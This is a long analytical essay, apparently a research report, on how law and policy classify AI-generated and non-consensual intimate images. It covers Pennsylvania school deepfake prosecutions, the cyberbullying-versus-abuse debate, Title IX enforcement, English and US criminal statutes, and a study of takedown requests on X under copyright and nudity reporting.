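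WHP 580's *New Law Tightens Reporting Rules After AI Child Porn Cases* (2026) quotes the bill's sponsor, Nikki Rivera, as saying there would be "no guesswork in whether or not the child meant to do it". This helps a teacher who is unsure what she has seen, but it also takes away her discretion, so a boy who made one picture, regretted it and deleted it is reported to the hotline in the same way as one who made 347 pictures.

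Whether the law would have changed the outcome in Lancaster depends partly on whose account is right. If the attorney general's office had the tip and the school's findings by December 2023, the authorities knew for about five months while pictures kept appearing. A report to ChildLine would at least have alerted a second agency.

### Other schools, other charges

Lancaster was the largest of several cases in Pennsylvania. In December 2025 a freshman at Radnor High School, a public school near Philadelphia, allegedly put the faces of five girls onto nude bodies and made sexual videos of them. He used an app called Movely from Apple's App Store and told friends he had spent $250 on it. 404 Media's *How Deepfakes Tore a High School Apart* reports that he stayed home the next morning, while the girls went to school with his friends, who were defending him. Parents said the district failed the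 girls even though it had had policies on bullying, harassment and sexual violence for years. In March 2026 they asked the governor for statewide standards on how schools should respond.

The authorities charged a juvenile with harassment in the Radnor case. In the Council Rock district in neighboring Bucks County, two middle school pupils who had made sexual deepfakes of 12 girls were charged with unlawful dissemination of sexually explicit material by a minor. Both charges appear in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Lancaster County teens who created AI nude images of classmates* (2026). So three groups of boys in the same part of Pennsylvania faced different charges for broadly similar conduct. The scale differed greatly, and the evidence may have too. Officials have declined to discuss the Radnor and Council Rock cases because juvenile proceedings are confidential, so outsiders can't tell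 how much of the difference in charges came from the facts and how much from prosecutors' decisions.

In the fall of 2025, AI-made nudes of several girls spread through a middle school in Lafourche Parish, Louisiana. One of the girls started a fight with a boy she accused of making them, and the school expelled her, making her the first pupil to face serious consequences. Two boys later faced charges, in what was probably the first prosecution under a new state law (Hollingsworth, 2026, *AP report*).

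The report doesn't give the school's reasons, but the order of events is easy to explain. Every school has a rule against fighting, and witnesses can say who fought. Tracing a picture through a dozen phones takes much longer, and in many schools nobody knows which rule covers it. The girl's case also resembles those in New Jersey, where administrators stopped seeing a child as a victim once she had hit back. The school's disciplinary records presumably list her as the aggressor in a fight.

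### The proposal to call it cyberbullying

Pfefferkorn's brief draws on a Stanford study she did with Shelby Grossman and Sunny Liu. Between June 2024 and February 2025, they interviewed 52 people, including staff of child protection groups and online platforms, police officers, legislators and two victims. They also obtained documents about incidents at five schools through public records requests to four school districts, in California, New Jersey, Texas and Washington.

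The researchers found that schools were mostly unprepared. Teachers generally had no training for such incidents, and schools usually had no plan. Some schools were slow to act on a tip, and some focused on discipline and neglected the victims. Most of the new state laws on AI-made CSAM did not mention schools or child offenders, and some of the legislators and aides who worked on them conceded that they hadn't really thought of children as offenders.

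Pfefferkorn recommends that states consider explicitly defining fake nudes as a form of cyberbullying. Almost every state already requires schools to have a bullying policy, so changing the definition would require schools to plan for fake nudes without creating a new system. She cites a Texas bill that would have added fake nudes to the state's definition and let public schools discipline pupils who released them or threatened to. She also wants states to say clearly whether teachers must report these incidents, and to keep child offenders from facing the same penalties as adults. A few states already require counseling or educational programs for young or first-time offenders.

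The study is better evidence about confusion in the law than about what happens in schools, because the researchers could not interview any school leaders and spoke to only one teacher. Their interviewees also disagreed about how common the problem is. Pfefferkorn concluded that it was probably not yet widespread, and noted how few incidents had been reported for a country with 54 million schoolchildren. A 2024 survey by the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, found that 15% of public school pupils knew of a sexually explicit deepfake of someone connected with their school, which seems to suggest the problem is more common. The two findings could both be right, since many pupils can know about the same picture.

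Illinois has tried something close to her proposal. Since July 1, 2026, the state's definition of cyberbullying has included AI-generated "digital replicas", and school districts have had to update their policies. *Illinois schools grapple with AI cyberbullying, deepfakes as new law takes effect* (Taxay, 2026) reports that superintendents were pleased to have clearer language to use with pupils and families. The state board of education was supposed to have guidance ready by the same date but was still writing it a week later. The law did not change the criminal statutes, so a pupil who makes a fake nude can still face a felony charge as well as school discipline.

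Existing school duties can't be relied on everywhere, because some schools don't have them. *Should Pennsylvania private schools have anti-bullying protocols?* (Webster, 2026) reports that private schools in the state aren't required to have such a protocol, and describes a family's campaign to change this. A wider definition of cyberbullying would therefore have done little at Lancaster Country Day, a private school. Radnor, a public school, had the policies, but its parents were still asking the governor for help. Definitions of cyberbullying that require repeated behavior would also cause problems.

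### The case for calling it sexual abuse

Rape crisis groups want the law to use a stronger term. *Pennsylvania cannot politicize child protection* (Romeo and Knoll, 2026) frames the question for legislators as whether AI-generated CSAM, including material made by children, is reportable child abuse. Gabriella Romeo works for a coalition that represents the state's rape crisis centers, and Susan Knoll works for YWCA Lancaster, which supports survivors of sexual violence. They quote a survivor from Lancaster County who asked for laws that recognize "real abuse with real victims and lifelong consequences".

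Their argument is mostly about what follows from the name. If the pictures count as child abuse, a teacher has to report them at once, an investigation can start while the pictures might still be taken down, and the girl is someone sexual assault centers are meant to help. They add that federal funding cuts have left those centers with less money for this work, and that survivors need much more than a reporting law.

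The victims' statements in court support the claim that the harm is grave. More than 100 pupils and parents attended the hearing in March. Girls described anxiety attacks, trouble concentrating on schoolwork and a fear that the pictures would resurface. One said she had needed trauma therapy before she could walk around her neighborhood. These victims may not be typical, because the case was unusually large and they chose to give statements, but "cyberbullying" seems too mild a word for the harm they described.

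The disagreement is narrower than the two names suggest. Pfefferkorn herself calls the behavior a form of image-based sexual abuse, and she and the rape crisis groups all want reporting laws to be clear about fake nudes. Romeo and Knoll don't ask for harsher sentences for children. The remaining dispute is whether three things must go together: an adult's duty to act, the punishment of the child who made the picture, and official recognition of what happened to the girl.

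| Approach | Who has to act | What the child who made the picture faces | How officials see the girl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberbullying, as in Illinois | The school, under its own policy | School discipline | A bullied pupil |
| Reportable abuse, under Pennsylvania's new law | Any mandated reporter, then the hotline and law enforcement | Whatever police, prosecutors and a juvenile court decide | A possible victim of child abuse |
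| Prosecution for sexual abuse of children, as in Lancaster | Police and prosecutors | A felony finding in juvenile court, with probation in this case | A crime victim who can address the judge |

A law can create a duty to act without setting a punishment, as Pennsylvania's new law does by requiring adults to report these incidents. Reports can still lead to punishment, because they all go to law enforcement, and a prosecutor can then bring charges that nobody would have considered if the school had dealt with the boy itself. Anyone who shares Pfefferkorn's doubts about prosecuting children has reason to worry about this. States could make prosecution less likely by sending young offenders to counseling after a report, as a few already do.

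A juvenile court can also classify an act as sexual abuse of children and still treat the offender as a child. The Lancaster boys admitted to 59 felonies and got probation, though some of the families may have found that too light.

Recognition of the victims is harder to separate from the charge. Pennsylvania normally closes juvenile hearings, but the attorney general's office explained that this one was open because the boys were admitting to offences that would be felonies for adults. The girls could therefore tell a full courtroom, including the boys, what the pictures had done to them. The Radnor girls, whose case led to a harassment charge, have had no such public hearing. A legislature could give victims that opportunity whatever the charge, but at present, putting the offence in a milder category can leave the victim with less acknowledgment. This is the best reason for the rape crisis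 groups to insist on the word "abuse", and people who don't want fourteen-year-olds in prison can accept it too.

### Title IX without an enforcer

Civil rights law could in principle recognize the harm and require the school to act without a criminal charge, because the case is against the school. Title IX requires a school to respond to sexual harassment whatever the school calls it, as the 2010 letter to administrators had stated.

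In April 2024, the U.S. Department of Education issued new Title IX regulations, and its published explanation of them said that online harassment could include the nonconsensual distribution of intimate images, including images altered or generated by AI. The regulations also made harassment easier to establish, because the conduct could be either severe or pervasive and no longer had to be both. They took effect that August, except in the 26 states where courts had blocked them. On January 9, 2025, a federal judge in Kentucky struck down the entire rule nationwide. The lawsuit was mainly about the rule's protection of transgender students, but the passage on AI lost its force too.

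Schools returned to the 2020 regulations. A fake nude can still be sexual harassment under them, but only if it is severe, pervasive and objectively offensive. A picture that one boy sends to one friend is arguably not pervasive, though it could become so if the friend forwards it.

Enforcement weakened much more than the legal standard did. The department's Office for Civil Rights keeps a public database of its agreements with schools. K-12 Dive, an education news site, found no agreements there about sexual harassment or assault in K-12 schools from the part of 2025 after President Trump's inauguration. The office reached 177 agreements of all kinds that year, down from 518 in 2024 and the fewest since 2013.

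Some decline is normal under a new administration. The total fell from 463 to 265 in 2021, President Biden's first year in office. But former officials told K-12 Dive that a transition usually brings only a brief pause, and that a whole year without agreements in such a large category was unheard of. Layoffs had cut the office's staff by about half and closed seven regional offices, including the one in Philadelphia. The department did not dispute the finding on harassment. It blamed a backlog of 20,000 cases, said it had settled more than 300 cases counting mediation, and argued that keeping transgender pupils out of girls' facilities protected girls from sexual violence.

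The department withdrew the layoff notices in January 2026, so harassment enforcement may have picked up since. But the federal government's prominent Title IX cases were still about transgender athletes, and it was losing them. A judge had dismissed its lawsuit against California by early September (Rector, 2026, *Title IX Doesn't Require Transgender Athletes' Exclusion, Judge Rules*), and another had dismissed its suit against Maine by early December (Modan, 2026, *Judge scraps Justice Department suit over Maine transgender student sports*).

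A girl whose school ignores a fake nude of her thus has much the same statutory right as she had in 2023, but she is less likely to find a federal official who will enforce it. Advocates who win a new definition of a harm category, whether cyberbullying, child abuse or harassment, also need an institution with the staff and the will to apply it.

Families can still sue, as the Lancaster families have done. For their Title IX claim, the tip should make it fairly easy to prove that the school knew. Deliberate indifference will be harder to prove if the school can show that it investigated and sent its findings to the attorney general's office. The families must also show that Title IX applies to a private school, which depends on whether the school received federal money. They cite a program that subsidizes schools' internet access and a pandemic relief program for employers. They filed the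 latest version of their complaint on November 23, 2026, three years after the tip.

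## From "revenge porn" to image-based sexual abuse

School duties and the laws on child sexual abuse material do not protect adults. In *Criminalizing Revenge Porn*, Citron and Franks (2014) describe a woman they call Jane, who let her boyfriend photograph her naked because he promised that only he would see the picture. After they broke up, he posted it on a website with her contact details. Strangers called and emailed her, many of them wanting sex. The police told her they could do nothing. Her state's harassment law required a course of conduct, and he had posted only once. He might have faced prosecution for publishing the picture if he had taken it secretly, but she had agreed to be photographed.

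Nearly every US state and England have since filled this gap, but with different kinds of offence. American courts have mostly upheld the new laws as protections of privacy. England began with an offence of causing distress and replaced it with a group of sexual offences. The choice of offence affects what prosecutors have to prove, whether newspapers can name the victim, and whether the law covers fake images.

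### Five names

Nobody is sure who coined "revenge porn". The 19th, a US news site, connects it with websites of the early 2000s that encouraged men to post pictures of their ex-girlfriends. The name didn't describe even these sites very well, because not everyone who supplied pictures was an ex seeking revenge. Hunter Moore, who ran the best-known site, also paid for pictures hacked from women's computers, according to the Women's Media Center's *Why Naming Online Harassment Accurately Matters*.

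American law professors Citron and Franks preferred "nonconsensual pornography", meaning the "distribution of sexually graphic images of individuals without their consent". This covers distributing hidden-camera recordings and films of rapes, but not taking a picture and keeping it, or only threatening to share one. Kamala Harris, as California's attorney general, used "cyber exploitation", which doesn't suggest that the woman provoked anything. But the term refers to neither images nor sex, so someone new to it could mistake it for almost any online scam.

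The British law professors Clare McGlynn and Erika Rackley proposed the term "image-based sexual abuse". In their 2016 briefing, *Image-Based Sexual Abuse*, they defined it as creating or distributing private sexual images without consent, including threats to share them. The term leaves out private pictures that aren't sexual, such as one of a Muslim woman without her usual headscarf, although the person shown may be just as distressed.

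It is unclear who coined the term "non-consensual intimate imagery". "Intimate" can cover more than "sexual", and the phrase describes the material without saying what kind of wrong somebody has done. Campaigners who want the wrong named dislike this, but it is convenient when discussing which harm category should apply.

People in the sex industry also object to the word "porn". Norma Buster, who did online sex work after her ex-boyfriend posted her pictures in 2015, told The 19th that the word can stigmatize sex workers, who are also victims of this abuse. But the victims' rights law firm where she works keeps "revenge porn" on its website next to the newer term, because many victims search for the old one.

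McGlynn and Rackley hoped that a better name would help change a culture that tolerates sexual coercion. The metaphor experiments give little reason to expect much from a change of wording alone. McGlynn and Rackley are more convincing when they argue that the old name misled legislators. "Porn" suggested that an image had to be obscene, or that the offender had to want sexual gratification, and "revenge" drew attention to the offender's motive. England's first law did depend on motive, though its drafters may simply have wanted a narrow offence.

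### The argument for a privacy offence

Citron and Franks start from the widely accepted idea that consent applies only to the context in which it was given. A man who gives his financial adviser his bank details hasn't agreed to their publication, and nobody blames him for trusting the adviser. Citron and Franks see no reason to treat a nude picture differently. They think people do so because of an old habit of discounting women's sexual boundaries and treating consent to one man as consent to everyone.

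They then argue that the harm is serious enough for criminal law. In a survey of 1,244 people by the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, a campaign group, more than half of the victims said their full name and social media profile had appeared beside the picture, and more than 80% reported severe distress and anxiety. Franks was the group's vice-president, and people who answer such a survey may have suffered more than most victims. But the practical harms don't depend on the survey, since employers search for applicants' names and rarely ask who posted the pictures they find.

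Citron and Franks consider civil lawsuits a poor alternative to criminal prosecution because most victims can't afford to sue, many offenders have no money, and winning doesn't retrieve a picture that has already spread. A Texas jury awarded one woman $1.2 billion against her ex-boyfriend, but she is unlikely to collect more than a small fraction of it. Some victims used copyright notices to get pictures removed, but the notices did not deter people from posting them. A conviction doesn't retrieve the picture either, so the argument for criminal law depends largely on deterrence. Citron and Franks reason that people fear a permanent criminal record more than a lawsuit they don't expect.

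The law already punishes some invasions of privacy. Federal statutes make it a crime to disclose certain medical information and government records, and voyeurism laws punish secret filming. But *Criminalizing Revenge Porn* (Franks, 2014), a guide for legislators, points out that voyeurism laws don't protect someone who gave a picture to one partner for private use. The new offence would extend the existing category of criminal invasions of privacy to cover that person.

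Citron and Franks use privacy as the legal category for the harm, which helps in the United States because courts there are used to balancing privacy against free speech. But they think the harm goes beyond privacy. They compare it to sexual assault and call it a frequent form of domestic violence.

### The argument for a sexual offence

McGlynn, Rackley and Houghton (2017), in *Beyond ‘Revenge Porn’*, want the law to recognize the sexual wrong directly. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

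1. People abuse private sexual images in many ways. They post an ex-partner's pictures, hack accounts, film secretly, photograph up women's skirts ("upskirting"), extort more images with threats, record rapes, and edit faces onto pornography.
2. These acts have a common character. The images are sexual, the offenders are mostly men and the victims mostly women, the harassment that follows is sexual too, the victim loses dignity and control over her sexual life, and other people play the harm down.
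3. Existing laws single out particular motives and settings, so they miss victims who suffer the same harm in another way.
4. A category built around the victim's experience would cover all these acts, and also methods that nobody has invented yet.
5. Sexual offences exist to protect sexual autonomy, and they require neither physical contact nor a wish for gratification.
6. Abuse of sexual images violates sexual autonomy, and victims often describe it as sexual assault, so it belongs with other forms of sexual violence.

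The claim about gaps in the law has the best support. English voyeurism law required a motive of sexual gratification, which excluded a man who filmed a woman to entertain his friends. It also applied only if the victim was doing a "private act", so it generally didn't cover a man who photographed up a woman's skirt as she walked around a supermarket.

The claim that these abuses share a common character is weaker. In two English police areas, women made 84 of the 100 complaints, which shows a pattern but not that every case is gendered. McGlynn and colleagues themselves discuss Tyler Clementi, an American student who killed himself in 2010 after his roommate secretly filmed him with a man and streamed it.

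"Beyond 'Revenge Porn': The Continuum of Image-Based Sexual Abuse" borrows the idea of a "continuum" from the sociologist Liz Kelly, who used the word both for events that merge into one another without a clear boundary and for events that share a common character. Criminal law has to define where an offence begins, which is difficult when there is no clear boundary. The continuum is therefore probably more useful as a checklist for legislators looking for gaps in the law than as the definition of a crime. England has legislated for these acts one at a time.

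### What changed in England

The *Criminal Justice and Courts Act 2015* made it an offence to disclose a private sexual photograph or film without the person's consent and with intent to cause them distress. Prosecutors couldn't prove this intent merely by showing that distress was a natural and probable result. A man who passed pictures around to impress his friends, or sold them, therefore had a good defence.

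The requirement was also hard to apply to ordinary cases. The UK Human Rights Blog's *‘Revenge porn’ is a misnomer* (2021) gives the example of Zara McDermott, a reality television star. Other people had twice shared intimate images of her, and she couldn't say whether either of them had meant to distress her. Prosecutors will struggle to prove intent in cases like hers.

Few reports led to charges. According to McGlynn and Rackley, 31 police forces recorded 1,160 incidents from April to December 2015. About 11% ended in a charge, and in 61% the police took no action against the alleged offender. Common reasons were a lack of evidence and victims withdrawing their support. Some victims may have withdrawn because newspapers could name them. In *Revenge porn* (2015), the law firm Kingsley Napley was somewhat puzzled that an offence meant to prevent distress gave complainants no anonymity. The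 figures don't show how often this happened, but they make it doubtful that the new offence deterred many people.

The *Online Safety Act 2023* replaced this offence with four new ones in the Sexual Offences Act 2003. The change took effect on January 31, 2024, and broadly followed 2022 recommendations from the Law Commission, the official law reform body.

| | 2015 offence | Offences since January 2024 |
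|---|---|---|
| Legal home | An act on criminal justice generally | The Sexual Offences Act 2003 |
| State of mind for sharing | Intention to cause distress | For the basic offence, intentional sharing without a reasonable belief in consent |
| Images | Exposed genitals or pubic area, or other sexual content | Also bare breasts or buttocks, many pictures in underwear, and use of the toilet |
| Fakes | Excluded if only the alteration made the picture sexual | Included if the picture appears to show the person |
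| Threats | Added in 2021, with intent to cause distress | Included, even if no picture exists |
| Maximum sentence | Two years | Six months for the basic offence, two years for the other three |
| Victim's anonymity | None under the statute | Automatic and lifelong |
| Sex offender register | No | Only for sharing for sexual gratification, and only above certain thresholds |

The three more serious offences are sharing to cause alarm, distress or humiliation, sharing for sexual gratification, and threatening to share. If a jury isn't sure about the motive, it can convict of the basic offence instead. A government circular on the *Online Safety Act* (2024) confirms that for this basic offence, prosecutors don't have to prove any particular reason for sharing.

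The change made more people guilty of an offence without raising the maximum sentence. An ex-partner who shares a woman's intimate picture to humiliate her still faces up to two years in prison. Someone who shares it as a joke probably committed no offence under the 2015 Act, but now faces up to six months.

The new category gave victims automatic anonymity, which campaigners previously had to request as a special exception. Jaffa Law's *Update to anonymity provisions for victims of image abuse* explains that the new offences joined a list in a 1992 statute that protects complainants in sexual cases. Parliament could have granted anonymity without classifying the offences as sexual, as it has for victims of forced marriage.

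The *Online Safety Act 2023* requires registration as a sex offender only if the offender shared the picture for his own or somebody else's sexual gratification. An adult must also have had a victim under 18 or received a sufficiently serious sentence. An offender under 18 must have been sentenced to at least a year in custody. McGlynn and colleagues had argued that motive shouldn't decide whether an act is sexual abuse. Parliament accepted this for guilt and victims' anonymity but not for registration, so a man who posts pictures purely to destroy a woman's reputation doesn't go on the register.

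The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* adds offences of taking an intimate picture without consent and of copying one that somebody shared only temporarily. Neither offence had come into force by July 2026. The Act also lets courts order convicted offenders to delete the images, and gives prosecutors up to three years to bring the minor charges. The government uses another name, "intimate image abuse", for all of this.

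### American privacy laws in court

By June 2024, 49 US states had made it a crime to share intimate images without consent, and South Carolina followed in 2025. Some states require an intent to harm or harass, while others punish anyone who knew, or should have known, that the person shown didn't consent. Citron and Franks apparently disagreed about motive too. Bennett & Bennett, a law firm whose blog opposes these statutes, quotes Citron calling for laws that punish only people who act "knowingly and maliciously", and says that Franks took the other side.

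Vermont's 2015 law requires an intent to "harm, harass, intimidate, threaten, or coerce". The leading case under it, *Vermont v. VanBuren*, upheld the law, but the prosecution failed. According to Justia, a woman sent nude pictures of herself to Anthony Coon in private Facebook messages. Rebekah VanBuren, who described herself as his girlfriend, got into his account, posted the pictures publicly and tagged the woman in them. VanBuren told the woman she would ruin her, and later asked a police officer whether the woman had "learned her lesson".

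The trial judge threw out the charge on free speech grounds, but the Vermont Supreme Court disagreed in 2018. It accepted that the law restricts protected speech and so had to be narrowly tailored to a compelling purpose, but found that the law met this test by protecting people's privacy. According to *State v. VanBuren* (2019), a prosecutor must prove both malicious intent and that the defendant knew the victim hadn't consented. Justice Marilyn Skoglund dissented, objecting to the state "protecting people from their own folly", Courthouse News reported.

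VanBuren still escaped conviction. In 2019 the court held that the charge couldn't stand, because the law didn't apply to pictures in which the victim had no reasonable expectation of privacy. The woman and Coon weren't in a relationship when she sent him the pictures, and prosecutors had no evidence that he had promised to keep them private or that she had asked him to. *Vermont Supreme Court Dismisses Nonconsensual Pornography Prosecution*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, asked whether the ruling meant that sending a picture to anyone forfeits privacy in it. The court didn't go that far, since a close relationship or a promise could have saved the case, but it did make the victim's relationship with Coon the deciding issue.

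This case is the clearest example of the category changing the result. On the same facts, an English court would now ask whether the woman had consented to VanBuren's post and whether VanBuren meant to humiliate her. The woman hadn't consented, and VanBuren plainly did mean to humiliate her. English law excuses people who share pictures already made public with consent, but these were sent in a private message. A privacy offence, by contrast, invites the court to examine how careful the victim was, which Citron and Franks wanted to avoid.

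The Illinois and Minnesota laws do not require malice, and the states' supreme courts also upheld them. In *People v. Austin* (2019), a woman had found nude pictures that someone else had sent to her fiancé. After the engagement ended and he blamed her for it, she sent copies to his relatives. The Illinois court treated the statute as a regulation of private information, similar to the rules that protect medical records, and applied a less demanding test than Vermont's court had. It saw no reason to require malice, since the loss of privacy is the same whatever the motive. *When Free Speech and Privacy Collide*, a law review article, recommends the opinion as a model for other courts.

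In *State v. Casillas* (2020), a man used his ex-girlfriend's passwords to get into her accounts, found sexual images of her and put them online. The Minnesota Supreme Court assumed that the law had to pass the strictest constitutional test and held that it passed. The state had a compelling reason to protect the people shown, and the law covered only images that they could reasonably expect to stay private.

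In April 2018, a Texas appeals court struck down a statute without a malice requirement, partly because it ignored the intent of the person sharing the image, but the state's highest criminal court reversed that decision in 2021. So far, courts seem to accept laws without a malice requirement but to require some limit based on the victim's privacy.

### Sextortion and the age of the victim

In sextortion, an offender threatens to expose a victim's sexual images unless the victim supplies more images, sexual acts or money. In 2016 Benjamin Wittes, Cody Poplin, Quinta Jurecic and Clara Spera of the Brookings Institution, a US research organization, published a study of 78 cases. As McGlynn and colleagues summarize, all the offenders were men, and 71% of the cases involved only minors as victims. Adult victims were mostly women. One offender had 15,000 webcam video captures.

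No federal law named the offence, so prosecutors assembled charges from laws on child pornography, extortion, hacking and stalking. Wittes and colleagues found that offenders received much lighter sentences when the victims were adults. The difference comes largely from the charges. Producing child pornography carries a minimum of 15 years in federal prison, while threatening someone's reputation to extort something of value carries a maximum of two. The man with the 15,000 videos, Luis Mijangos, pleaded guilty to hacking and wiretapping and got six years, even though dozens of his victims were minors.

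Some difference in penalties is justified because children are easier to coerce. But a man who forces a girl to make sexual videos the day before her eighteenth birthday faces at least 15 years in prison, and if he starts a day later, prosecutors may have only lesser charges for nearly the same conduct. Wittes and colleagues proposed a federal sextortion offence to narrow the gap.

Their study is good evidence that the category affects punishment, though it can't fully separate this effect from differences between cases. Prosecutors may have found the child cases worse in other ways, such as the number of victims. The sample also includes only cases that reached the authorities and that researchers could find.

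### Is "sexual abuse" too broad?

In 2016 the British government declined to class "revenge porn" as a sexual offence, arguing that it involved no sexual contact, intent or gratification. The Irish Law Reform Commission took a similar view that year and emphasized privacy. McGlynn and colleagues answer that English law already includes sexual offences without contact, such as grooming and indecent exposure. The law also does not always require gratification, and research on rapists finds that many want power, revenge or entertainment.

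This refutes the argument that the category can't include images, but it doesn't settle whether it should. McGlynn and colleagues quote several victims who called what happened to them a sexual crime, including the actor Jennifer Lawrence, whose photographs a hacker stole. Sophie Maddocks, a researcher, told The 19th that practitioners see symptoms in these victims very like those of other sexual abuse victims. Other victims may care most about the betrayal or a lost job, and none of this evidence shows how common each view is.

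Another worry is excessive punishment, especially of the young. In McGlynn and Rackley's police figures, about 30% of the offences involved people under 19. A seventeen-year-old who forwards a picture because everyone else is doing it has done something cruel, but the label "sex offender" could follow him for decades. England separated the category from the sex offender register and gave the basic offence a low maximum sentence. This seems a good compromise, although employers and neighbors who hear of a conviction may not know the difference.

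Cases motivated by money or amusement are harder to fit into the category of sexual abuse. A boy who passes a picture around for laughs may have no sexual interest in it and no wish to hurt the girl. McGlynn and colleagues reply that she loses control of her image either way, and that a law based on his motives would overlook her. They are right that his motive doesn't determine whether he has done wrong, but it still matters for his sentence and for choosing a program that might stop him from doing it again.

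When a gang demands money, "sexual abuse" describes only part of what happened. A teenager who has paid a blackmailer needs his bank to stop the transfer as urgently as he needs a counselor, and only fraud teams and payment companies can help stop it. He would do best if the case counted as both sexual abuse and financial crime.

### When the picture is a fake

Suppose a man takes an ordinary photograph from a colleague's public profile and uses a nudify app on it. She had no expectation of privacy in the photograph, since she published it herself. The naked body isn't hers, so the picture reveals nothing true about her. The American privacy offences are all hard to apply to this case. The Illinois offence, for example, required that the defendant obtain the image in circumstances showing that it was meant to stay private, but this man got the image from an app.

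England's 2015 Act applied the same logic openly. It excluded any picture that was private and sexual only because somebody had altered it. When McGlynn and Rackley asked the government to change this, a minister replied that altered images were "still distressing" but couldn't do as much harm as a record of "real private, sexual events". Fakes were already common; one campaigner estimated in 2013 that 12% of nonconsensual pornography had been edited. Scotland's 2016 law included altered images.

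McGlynn and colleagues tried to treat fakes as a violation of privacy. They argued that even a public photograph becomes private once somebody edits it into a sexual one, because the woman has lost the freedom to choose how to present her sexual self. This is an unusual meaning of "private", since nobody learns anything about her from a fake. Their argument is about her loss of control, so it rests on sexual autonomy even though they call it privacy.

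Defamation law deals with falsehoods, so it works only while viewers believe the picture. If the man labels it as AI-generated, he has said nothing false about her, but her colleagues have still seen it and she still has to work with them. The rule England adopted in 2023 avoids this problem because it depends on whether the image appears to show her and whether she consented to his sharing it. In the United States, legislators have passed separate laws for fakes, including the federal Take It Down Act of 2025. Judges can't simply uphold these laws by citing *Austin* or *Casillas*, which concerned real images that the women shown had good reason to think would stay private.

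A fake that its maker never shows to anyone is the hardest case for a privacy theory, because the maker has disclosed nothing, true or false. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Provisions regarding intimate image-related offences in Data (Use and Access) Act*, provisions of the 2025 act that took effect on February 6, 2026 made it a crime in England to create a fake intimate image of an adult without consent, or to ask someone else to make one. Sexual autonomy can explain why this wrongs the person depicted, but its defenders then have to explain why making a realistic image is a crime even if it stays private, when making a pencil drawing is not.

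## Sexual images made with AI and the rules that get them removed

Most criminal laws on intimate images punish the person who shares a picture but don't require websites to remove it. Removal is usually the most urgent remedy for a victim whose picture is spreading. Until recently, the chance of removal could depend on which reporting form the victim filled in.

### Fifty pictures on X

*Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes the closest thing to a controlled test of this. The researchers used an AI model to generate pictures of five women who don't exist, nude from the waist up with their faces showing. They checked that the faces didn't match anyone real, using facial recognition software and reverse image searches. Then they opened ten accounts on X (formerly Twitter) and posted all five pictures from each, for a total of 50 posts.

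The researchers posed as the women shown and reported the posts from five of the accounts as copyright violations and those from the other five as non-consensual nudity, which X's rules forbid even when the picture is a deepfake. The copyright reports began "I own the copyright to this photo" and the nudity reports began "This is a photo of me". Both then said that the woman did not consent to the post and wanted it removed immediately.

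X removed all 25 pictures in the copyright group within 25 hours, after an average of 20.3 hours. It removed none of the other 25 in the three weeks the researchers watched. It also temporarily suspended the five accounts in the copyright group and did nothing to the other five, although it promises in its nudity policy to immediately and permanently suspend whoever first posts such a picture.

Both groups contained the same five pictures, so the pictures can't explain the difference. But the reports differed in a few other ways. A brief copyright message had failed in a trial run, so the final version included extra legal statements. X asks for a street address and a link to the original picture on its copyright form, and for official identification on its nudity form. The copyright reports were also submitted about a week later. X never answered the nudity reports, so outsiders can't tell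 whether a moderator rejected them or nobody read them.

X handled the copyright reports in batches, removing each woman's pictures within minutes of each other, so the 25 removals may reflect only about five decisions. Even so, chance is an unlikely explanation. If X had picked five of the ten batches at random, the chance of picking exactly the five copyright batches would have been 1 in 252.

It is unclear how far the result generalizes. The experiment covered only X, in 2024, when no federal law required the platform to remove non-consensual nudity, and it used only pictures of young white women. The accounts were new, and the average post got about eight views. X might have acted faster on a picture with thousands of views or a complaint from somebody famous. But most victims aren't famous, and a picture seen by only eight people can do a lot of harm if they are the woman's colleagues.

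### Why copyright notices work quickly

Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the law behind each form. A website that hosts a user's copy of someone else's photograph can owe the copyright owner damages, up to $150,000 per work if the infringement is willful. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 protects the website from these claims if it removes the copy promptly after receiving a valid notice and has a policy of closing repeat infringers' accounts.

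To send a notice, the owner must identify the original and the copy, give her contact details and state that she believes in good faith that the use is unauthorized. She must also declare, under penalty of perjury, that she owns the copyright or acts for the owner. If the person who posted the copy sends a counter-notice, the website can restore the copy after two or three weeks unless the owner sues.

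This gives the website little reason to investigate. Removing a picture takes almost no effort, while refusing could get the website sued. When a complaint was about nudity, Section 230 protected the website whether or not it removed the picture. "Legal pressure works; platform goodwill doesn't," said Qiwei Li, the study's lead author, in *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online?* (Hindi, 2026).

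Li is probably right, but the experiment shows only that the category changed the outcome, not why. A copyright notice is also easier to process, because the claimant has sworn that she owns the picture and the moderator can take her word for it. X allows consensual adult nudity, so a moderator who gets a nudity report has to decide whether the woman agreed to the post. Repeating the experiment now that federal law requires platforms to remove non-consensual nudity would help separate the two explanations.

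Many victims of deepfakes can't honestly use the copyright form. A woman has a reasonable claim if somebody put her own selfie through a nudify app, but if someone else took the picture, she would have to swear falsely that she owns the copyright. And if an AI model learned her face from dozens of pictures, there may be no single original for her to cite.

Filing an honest claim can also put a victim in danger, because X forwards her full name, email address and street address to the person who posted the picture, who may be a man she is hiding from. Some victims pay a service to file notices for them, but others can't afford one.

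The notices in the experiment were not truthful either. The women were fictional, the researchers had generated their addresses at random, and US copyright law doesn't protect pictures made entirely by AI. Li and colleagues acknowledged using the process outside its intended purpose but thought the public benefit justified it. X accepted all 25 claims, so it can't have checked them carefully. That lack of scrutiny speeds up removal for victims, and would do the same for people who file false claims.

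### The Take It Down Act

The Take It Down Act, enacted in May 2025, set a removal deadline specifically for intimate images. It also made it a federal crime to knowingly publish such images online without the consent of the person shown, or to threaten to publish them. If the victim is an adult, the publication must be intended to cause harm or actually cause it. If the victim is a minor, the offender must have intended to abuse or harass the minor, or to arouse someone sexually. The maximum prison sentence for publishing is two years when the victim is an adult and three when the victim is a minor.

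For a real picture of an adult, prosecutors must also show that someone made or obtained it in circumstances where the person pictured could reasonably expect privacy. Congress left this requirement out for fakes, so the Act, unlike many state privacy offences, can cover a nudified copy of a public profile picture.

The removal duty took effect on May 19, 2026. Platforms that mainly host users' posts must let victims request removal, explain the process in plain language and take the picture down within 48 hours of a valid request. They must also make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies. In trial runs on X, Li and colleagues had found that reporting one copy left the duplicates online, even when the same account had posted them. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, enforces the duty and can seek $53,088 per violation, according to Hindi.

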